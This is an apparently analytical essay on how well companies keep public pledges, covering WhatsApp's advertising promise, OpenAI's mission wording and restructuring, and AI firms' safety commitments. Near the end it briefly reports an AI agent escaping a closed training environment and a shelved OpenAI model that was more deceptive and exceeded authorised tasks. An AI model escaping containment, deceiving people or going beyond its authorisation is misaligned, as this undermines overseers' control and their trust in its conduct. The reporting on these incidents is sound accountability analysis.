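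In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its annual fee, its main alternative to advertising revenue. That August it announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook, partly to improve the targeting of ads on Facebook. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of the ad targeting. When the European Commission reviewed Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook had said it could not reliably match accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that Facebook staff had known at the time that such matching was possible, and in May 2017 it fined the company €110 million for giving misleading information. Facebook said the errors were not intentional. The fine was well under 1% of the purchase price, and the Commission did not reverse its approval of the purchase.

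Meta began putting advertisements in WhatsApp in June 2025, 13 years after the blog post and 11 years after the purchase. It placed them in a separate tab for status updates and channels, which 1.5 billion people used each day, and not in private chats. This abandoned the 2012 position that WhatsApp did not sell advertisements, though Koum's 2014 promise may have survived if read literally, since the advertisements do not interrupt conversations.

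The WhatsApp pledge lasted longer than any of Google's specific commitments that later lapsed, and longer than an outsider might have expected from an owner that made its money from advertising. The presence of WhatsApp's founders probably helped at first. Their contracts let them collect all their Facebook shares early if the company introduced ways of making money from WhatsApp without their consent, but users had no such protection. Acton, one of the founders, left in 2017 after disagreements over advertising. Facebook's lawyers argued that the clause did not apply because the company had only explored such plans, and he gave up shares worth about $850 million. He later put $50 million into Signal, a rival ad-free messaging app owned by a nonprofit.

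## OpenAI's mission from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would be free of any need to make money. In 2016 it applied to the US tax authority for recognition as a charity, according to Mon Valley Independent's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* (2024). Ten years later it still describes its purpose as benefiting humanity, but it sells advertising, keeps the workings of its best models secret and is preparing to list its shares.

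### The mission on the tax returns

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to describe its mission every year on Form 990, a public tax return, so outsiders can track its wording more closely than they can at Google or Facebook. Willison (2026) collected the descriptions from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, and notes that the tax authority can use them to judge whether an organisation is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption.

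| Tax years | Central aim | Safety | Open sharing | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Digital intelligence "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes | Yes |
| 2018–2019 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Dropped | Yes |
| 2020 | "As a whole" dropped | Unchanged | No | Yes |
| 2021 | "General-purpose artificial intelligence that benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | No | Yes |
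| 2022–2023 | AI that "safely benefits humanity" | "Safely" added; "safe AI technology" kept | No | Yes |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | None | No | Dropped |

OpenAI files each tax return long after the year it covers. Altman signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the company finished restructuring.

OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely" only in its tax returns for 2022 and 2023, according to the wordings listed in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The returns for 2016 to 2021 referred to "safe AI technology" instead, and the return for 2024 was the first to leave out safety altogether. Despite its own list, the article makes the common mistake of saying that every return before 2024 contained "safely". It also counts six changes,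 but the six versions it lists amount to five.

### How much the deletion matters

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the deletion and considers it a significant shift. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* reports that he takes it as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products. The edit coincided with the restructuring and came while OpenAI was facing lawsuits that blamed its products for deaths. Ebrahim also cites a news report that the company had disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

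OpenAI had already used almost the same sentence in its Charter, published in April 2018, with a definition of AGI in the middle. In a December 2024 passage that Gioino quotes, OpenAI said it had "rephrased" its mission this way when it created its for-profit arm in 2019, and that the new words served "the same goal". OpenAI's website and tax returns therefore gave different mission statements for more than seven years, until it changed the tax returns to match in 2025.

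OpenAI still mentions safety in some of what it publishes. In its Charter, it promises to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI". Even its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in the account of the year's work.

Ebrahim's best argument is that a mission with no mention of safety will make it hard to hold OpenAI's directors to account, because the restructuring agreement requires them to consider only the mission, and not money, when they decide safety questions. OpenAI could reply that a mission to benefit all of humanity already rules out causing a catastrophe, but people could still disagree about whether it rules out smaller risks.

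The edit is weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. Suppose that 60% of companies that had decided to put profit before safety would make such an edit during a restructuring, and that 40% of companies that hadn't would make it too, because their lawyers wanted the same text everywhere. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 50% suspicion to 60%. These figures are invented, but a much higher ratio is hard to defend because the replacement was a sentence the company had been using since 2018.

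The other deleted clause is more revealing. OpenAI described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in its tax returns for 2019 to 2023, when it had a for-profit subsidiary and was taking billions of dollars from Microsoft. At best, this was true only of the nonprofit parent. The clause is a good example of decoupling, and deleting it made the mission statement more accurate. Anyone relying on the tax returns would have seen no warning during the years when OpenAI's incentives changed most.

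### From nonprofit to capped profit

OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2015, so nobody could own shares in it and its board answered to no investors. Its founders could gain little from it beyond their salaries. Backers had pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations.

By 2019 OpenAI had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. That March it created a subsidiary in which investors and employees could earn a limited return. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, but Ebrahim notes that it did not get a seat on that board.

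The caps left investors with most of the usual incentives. Someone who invested $1 million could receive up to $100 million, so the limit would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. The subsidiary also gave employees a financial stake in the company's growth, which the nonprofit could not have done.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave few details. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

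The board had complete legal control of OpenAI but still had to reinstate Sam Altman days after firing him in November 2023. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers that ran it, so the staff could have rebuilt much of the company at Microsoft, leaving the nonprofit in control of very little.

Both sides appealed to the mission. In their letter, the employees accused the directors of undermining it and reported being told that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". As in Besley and Ghatak's model, the employees may have believed they were defending the mission they had joined for. But many were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's later review, the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and had nothing to do with product safety. The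 crisis therefore shows little about whether profit prevailed over safety. It is good evidence, though, that a board's formal powers may be useless if staff and the main investor oppose it.

### The public benefit corporation

In late 2024 investors put in a further $6.6 billion, which would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without caps on profit. OpenAI then proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, while Musk was suing over the change and after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Their conditions shaped the final agreement.

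On 28 October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation gave up its claim on all the profits above the caps, but it appoints every member of the company's board, whatever its share of the stock. Gioino and Ebrahim both confuse ownership with control when they describe the nonprofit as having given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

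Suppose that the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion, which is an invented figure, and that OpenAI eventually pays out V trillion dollars. Under the old structure the nonprofit would have received whatever was left above the caps, or V − 1. Under the new one it receives 0.26V. The two are equal when

V − 1 = 0.26V, which gives V ≈ 1.35.

The exchange probably made the charity richer if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but poorer if AI transforms the economy, which is the future OpenAI's mission is about. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion, the charity gets $260 billion, when before the exchange it would have got nothing. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the charity gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion, though it also has a right to extra shares if the price rises far enough, which would narrow that gap. The exchange also means investors now gain from every extra dollar of profit.

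In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a share sale. It said it had not settled the timing because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, which puts the company's value at $852 billion. Given what Guiso and colleagues found about listed companies, a listing would be a good time to revisit any forecast about OpenAI.

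*Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman told Vanity Fair the mission would come before the share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls". Larry Page made a similar promise to Google's investors in 2004. Altman's promise is somewhat more believable because he has no equity in OpenAI, but he made it before the company had a public share price that could fall.

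### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI argues that it needed the capital to pursue its mission, and that the foundation remains in charge. The argument about capital is strong, but it depends on the Charter's claim that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out. Microsoft alone invested about 100 times as much as all the donors had given, so anyone who accepts that claim has to accept that OpenAI couldn't have remained a pure charity. Someone who rejects the claim can reply that OpenAI could have stayed small and studied safety.

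But OpenAI's need for investors doesn't determine how large a stake its charity should keep. Ebrahim points out that when the nonprofit insurer Health Net converted in 1992, California's regulators required 80% of the equity to go to a health foundation. He also cites *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, a public benefit corporation owned by a nonprofit institute. These cases show that a charity can keep a majority stake. But neither organization had to raise nearly as much money as OpenAI, so they don't show that OpenAI's charity could have kept a majority while the company still raised what it needed.

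Critics and investors describe the foundation's control very differently. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the new structure, found that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. These nine are supposed to ensure that the company puts its mission first while they also seek to raise the company's valuation. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns on the restructuring, describes safety and security as the "narrow domain" in which the nonprofit kept total control.

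Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, raises the opposite concern, warning investors that directors with little or no equity can sacrifice profits to the mission and that investors can't hold them to account. He compares them with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000, and considers that experiment in independent governance a spectacular failure.

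Fried is right that the directors have the power, but the critics have good reason to doubt that they will use it. The only board that used it against OpenAI's management, in 2023, lost within a week. Since then, most of the people who would have to overrule the company have also run it.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reproduces a *New York Times* report that the foundation's holdings grew from about $14 million to $167 billion during 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end. That comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation had owned the new shares for only two months and they aren't easy to sell. Its grants over the next few years will be better evidence of whether the restructuring helped the charity's cause.

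### Openness

In its first tax returns, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". Its founders had already agreed privately that it would share less later. In January 2016, a month after the launch, Sutskever emailed that it would make sense to start "being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, not that OpenAI had to share its science. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024, during its dispute with him.

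OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and it dropped the sharing clause from its tax return for that year. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version for nine months because it feared misuse. In 2020 it offered the next version, GPT-3, only as a service on its own terms. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data or methods, citing competition and safety.

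Here a change of wording did predict conduct, although the Charter would have been more useful to a forecaster than the tax return, which came out a year later. It is harder to say whether the change was drift or adaptation, because a company would keep its models secret whether it sincerely feared misuse or wanted to protect a commercial lead. In OpenAI's April 2026 principles, Altman calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", though he credits it with leading the company to release its technology gradually.

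Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. That August the company released two language models that anyone could download and run, its first since GPT-2. They were less capable than its best models, so OpenAI regained some of its early openness while keeping the models it sold closed.

### The promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI's most unusual pledge, made in its Charter, is to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first. In more than eight years, OpenAI has never announced that a rival met this condition. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with an emphasis on safety.

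To invoke the pledge, OpenAI's leaders would have to conclude that a competitor was both trustworthy and ahead of them, and they have strong reasons not to. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood the term, and a company that expects to build AGI first will never think the condition has been met. If a rival did pull ahead, OpenAI could still argue that the rival didn't share the right values.

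OpenAI came closest to combining with a rival during the board crisis. Reuters reported that the directors who had dismissed Altman approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and most of those directors soon lost their seats. It isn't clear that they had the Charter in mind, but the episode suggests that directors who tried to carry out the pledge against the wishes of staff who owned shares would risk losing their seats.

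The April 2026 principles contain a milder version of the Charter's pledge. OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation would be valuable, but it doesn't require OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Outsiders can't fairly accuse OpenAI of breaking the Charter's pledge, but they shouldn't expect OpenAI to carry it out.

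### Advertising as a last resort

In May 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he thought of advertising as "a last resort" for OpenAI's business and found combining it with AI "uniquely unsettling". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and on 9 February it began showing them to adults in the United States who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. This reversal came 21 months after Altman's remark, compared with 13 years for the same reversal at WhatsApp.

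OpenAI's decision to carry advertising broke no pledge, because Altman had only described his attitude to it and had allowed for it as a last resort. The company defends the decision by saying that only about one in 20 ChatGPT users paid for the service, and that advertising lets it offer more people a better free version. It presented the decision as serving its mission by making AI more accessible.

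But OpenAI still had alternatives. Its subscriptions were growing quickly, investors were still offering it tens of billions of dollars, and it could have put tighter limits on free use. Advertising was a last resort only if OpenAI intended to keep spending and growing as fast as it could. Altman may well have meant what he said in 2024 and later decided that funding his other plans mattered more than his dislike of advertisements.

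OpenAI made some more specific promises about the new product. It said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not sell users' conversations to advertisers, and that it would not show advertisements to people under 18 or alongside topics such as health and politics. Outsiders can partly check these promises, for instance by comparing the answers that accounts with and without advertising get to the same questions. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements and warned in *The New York Times* that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. She expected the first advertisements to follow the rules, but worried that OpenAI would face growing pressure to override them. Google's experience supports that worry, since its promise about paid inclusion in search results lasted only eight years.

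In June 2026 OpenAI also called for laws restricting targeted advertising to minors. Backing a law is usually better evidence of commitment than a promise, because a company can't quietly repeal the law later. But these laws would cost OpenAI little, since it already said it did not advertise to minors, and would cost competitors such as Meta much more.

### The statements of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI published several new statements of what it stands for, including a set of principles in April. The principles use the term AGI only twice, once in stating the mission, whereas AGI is the subject of nearly every part of the 2018 Charter. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as more political and more concerned with the present. Altman says in it that OpenAI wants to put general AI into the hands of as many people as possible, because otherwise a few companies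 would control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman leaves out another possibility, a world with many competing providers. He defines decentralisation as wide access to AI, which lets OpenAI remain a central supplier while claiming to spread power. The principles also help justify OpenAI's spending. Altman attributes decisions that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue, to a belief in universal prosperity. He may believe it, but a company that wanted only to dominate its market would buy the same computing power, so the principle doesn't help outsiders tell which motive is behind the spending.

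OpenAI returned to safety in *Built for broad benefit*, writing that powerful systems must remain safe and "subject to human control". Altman and Brockman developed this point on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal, under which AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and each company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing one. The thresholds could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that gave every correct next word a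 probability of one in eight would score 8.

Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is much stronger than the mission statement, because it names something OpenAI would give up. But Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

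That is too harsh on the design, since a checkable pledge would need a shared measure and a series of thresholds. But it is fair about the present, because OpenAI has not committed to stopping at any particular score. The proposal also has the same weakness as the output deal in Farrell and Rabin's example, because OpenAI would want its competitors to accept limits even if it planned to cheat.

OpenAI's conduct gives the statement some support. Constantin reports that in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't measure how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, and a company that feared regulators might have paused too. The pause is still better evidence than a stated principle, though a deliberate pause before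 any accident would have been stronger evidence.

The November statement was also an early test of OpenAI's April promise to be transparent when its principles change, since limits on superintelligence would trade some empowerment for resilience. Altman and Brockman argued openly for the limits, whereas the public learned of the edit to the tax return because Ebrahim read the form.

### What research on nonprofits would have predicted

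In 2015, someone who knew the research on nonprofits and foresaw how much money AI would attract could have predicted OpenAI's change of legal form fairly well. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the nonprofit form is least attractive when the possible profits are largest. Tremblay-Boire and Cornforth also both warn about dependence on a dominant funder, and OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft for several years. In 2024, investors went further than most charities' funders ever do by making their money conditional on a new structure.

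A forecaster who relied on base rates would have done much worse. The conversion rate among US nonprofit hospitals implied only about a 3% chance of converting over ten years. Those hospitals were a poor comparison for a leading AI laboratory because few of them could have raised billions of dollars by converting.

The events of 2023 resemble Berlan's case studies, in which rival groups of insiders competed to set a nonprofit's direction. OpenAI introduced advertising and its new structure after Altman's side won, although the need for money might have led another chief executive to do much the same. The research on social enterprises suggests that advertising is a risk, because it adds customers, the advertisers, whom OpenAI's mission does not single out for help.

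The wording of OpenAI's mission only partly fits the research. Koch and colleagues found that charities' mission statements tended to persist and did not change in response to money. OpenAI's financial clause did survive for years after the investors arrived, but OpenAI then replaced the whole text at once. Nothing in this research would have led readers to expect OpenAI to add "safely" in 2022, while commercial pressure was growing.

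These matches are easier to find in hindsight. If OpenAI had remained a nonprofit, Hwang and Lund's work on the foundations behind Carlsberg and IKEA would have seemed to explain that outcome. The research also gave little reason to expect the compromise of 2025, in which investors got uncapped shares and the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the board. Glaeser and Shleifer came closest to anticipating it, because they thought a nonprofit's commitment was credible only as long as the law restricted conversion. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the company changed it after talks with two attorneys general who had the power to object.

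## How AI companies have kept specific pledges

Since 2023, OpenAI and its competitors have made specific promises, such as testing models before release, publishing safety policies and setting aside computing power for research. Unlike OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity, these promises can be checked, and several groups have scored how well the companies kept them.

### Eight promises to the White House

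In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the text of the commitments set no standard for success. It therefore splits them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and answers these for all 16 companies using only what each had published by the end of 2024.

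The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
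| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in their text and full marks in their detailed scores. The top score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically, while the other half averaged 84%.

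A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, not that it broke the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scores can also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also excluded leaks and news reports, so a company could hide a failure from it by not publishing it.

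Many of the questions were hard to answer. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76% of them. About half the final answers were yes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time.

The study also can't show how much the pledge changed companies' conduct, because Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023 and none for companies that never signed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had both kinds of comparison in their study of the Business Roundtable. Some of the promised conduct also predated the pledge. OpenAI had published a report on GPT-4's dangers, including tests by outsiders, four months before it promised the White House this kind of reporting and testing.

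The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Having the staff to write and publish safety documents probably explains more of this gap than eagerness to sign. Six of the first seven belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety whose members are the largest developers. The seventh, Inflection, also signed early but scored 37%, no better than most of the later group.

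### The Seoul deadline

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy AI systems if they could not sufficiently mitigate the risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They also promised that before the next summit, in February 2025, they would each publish a safety framework explaining which dangers they would test for and how they would respond. Four more companies joined later.

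This promise had a deadline and required a public document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 companies have published a framework. IBM and Samsung published related material, and six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, published nothing. The 60% success rate is close to the bottom of the range for corporate emissions targets.

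The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to publish, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their frameworks in February 2025, within days of the summit's opening. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft and said it would finish the framework within three months, but took six.

Companies had promised more than to publish a framework, and The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog, found just after the deadline that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of the promise. The frameworks themselves also commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as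 pausing development, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

A company that copied the best passage from each of its competitors would have scored 54%, so stronger promises were clearly possible, even though nuclear power is a demanding standard for such a young industry. The scores do not measure what companies do in practice. Many signatories kept their promise to publish a document, but the document committed them to so little that its terms would be very hard to break.

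For the newest audit, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades measure whether the reviewers consider a company's safety work adequate, so a company could keep every promise and still fail. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its views. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

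Separately from the grades, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised this work a share of OpenAI's computing power: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The four years end in July 2027.

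OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, just after both its leaders resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how the 20% would be counted, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the last year.

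OpenAI didn't comment for that story. When five senators asked in 2024 whether it would honour the promise, it said it was doing so and that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. It repeated the 20% figure but didn't say how much it had used so far. NDTV also quotes Altman referring to "safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI has a point, because the original announcement said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power to "superintelligence alignment" and described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate and additional. If OpenAI now counts that work towards the 20%, it has made the promise easier to keep.

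Because the pledge covers only computing power "secured to date", it also becomes easier to keep each year as OpenAI's total grows. If that total tripled every year, an invented rate, OpenAI would have 27 times as much computing power in July 2026 as in July 2023, and 20% of the original amount would be about 0.7% of the new total. OpenAI could supply that in the final year with little effect on its other work. It may therefore keep the literal promise by the deadline, even though the researchers it hired to do the work went without the computing power in 2023 and 2024, when a fifth of its computers would have been much harder to spare. Outsiders won't know either way unless OpenAI publishes accounts of how it used the computing power.

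### Google's late report

The White House commitments required companies to publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of safety tests. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without publishing a report. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It published a six-page summary about three weeks later and a longer report in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them.

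The commitment tied the report to a model's public release but didn't say how soon the report had to follow, or whether an experiment counted as a release. Google relied on that ambiguity, but its reading is hard to accept because anyone could use the model, and the public most needs to know about a model's dangers when it first appears. Still, Google did publish the report, and three weeks is a short delay.

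A few weeks later, OpenAI relied on a different gap in the pledge when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. This was easier to defend because the original White House text covered only models more powerful than the industry's best.

Wang and colleagues gave Google 86% for public reporting, but their evidence ended three months before the Gemini release. A high audit score can go out of date quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI developers' transparency about their main models improved in 2024 and then declined in 2025.

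### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. The company later described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If its safeguards were inadequate for its models, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its competitors were doing.

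The policy did affect some releases. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Days earlier, though, the company had narrowed its security standard for such models to exclude some threats from its own staff.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it would delay development only if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral promises to stop made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace. In place of the old pledge, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models, a public list of safety goals and some outside review.

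The argument is reasonable, and the new reports may be worth more than an untested pledge. But this isn't a clear case of adapting to new circumstances. People already expected competition in 2023, and the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold despite that competition. Anthropic had also just raised $30 billion from investors, who would presumably have been unhappy about a pause.

The revised version is also much weaker evidence of commitment, because an uncommitted company could easily make the same promise, and Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in the lead. To its credit, Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had weakened commitments without publicly logging the changes, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible update from a retreat.

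### What Anthropic refused the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic published the new policy, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Amodei and gave him until that Friday to drop two other restrictions, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

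Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

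Anthropic may have had several motives besides principle. Many of its staff joined because of its mission, and if it had given in, it might have lost researchers who are harder to replace than a contract. The refusal was also popular, and Claude soon became the most downloaded free app on Apple's US App Store. Amodei also argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons, and a company might refuse to sell an unreliable product for that use to protect itself.

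But the threats came before the decision, so Anthropic knew that refusing would be expensive, while the burst of publicity was much harder to foresee. It later told a court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in revenue. OpenAI and Google faced a similar choice and accepted "lawful purpose" terms, though both say they oppose the same two uses. Anthropic's refusal is probably the best evidence that a stated limit has constrained an AI company when keeping to it was expensive.

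It is evidence only about those two limits, however, not about Anthropic's other promises. The company was otherwise eager for military work, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. In a single week, it kept one restriction at great expense and gave up its promise to pause. Someone who predicted both decisions from a general judgement of whether the company was trustworthy would have got one of them wrong.

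### OpenAI's shelved model

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

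OpenAI gave up revenue by withholding the model while competitors were gaining ground. It had said for years that it would hold back models that failed its safety tests, so this decision counts as keeping a promise. But a company with no interest in safety might have done the same. Businesses pay for AI agents that work unsupervised, and an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, and a public accident at that time would have been especially expensive. It had a stronger model on the way and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so shelving the earlier version may have set the company back little more than a month.

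Outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or how close the decision was. The decision would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the pass mark beforehand, since a company can adjust a private standard to suit the model it wants to release.

### Kept, revised or dropped

| Pledge | How specific | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| White House signatories: protect children, advance privacy | Vague | Impossible to score with confidence |
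| Seoul signatories: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Dated, with a visible product | 12 of 20 published one; most of the rest gave no public explanation |
| OpenAI: 20% of compute for alignment | A number and a date, but no method of counting | Reinterpreted; due July 2027 |
| Google: a report with each major model | Clear trigger, no deadline | Late for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Clear trigger, judged by Anthropic | Revised openly in 2026 |
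| Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons | Two named uses | Kept against the Pentagon's demands |
| xAI: benefit corporation status | Legal status | Dropped without notice in 2024 |

The last row is the clearest case of a company dropping a commitment without saying so. In 2023 xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". According to the Future of Life Institute, it quietly gave up that status in May 2024 but kept describing itself as a benefit corporation for another year in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

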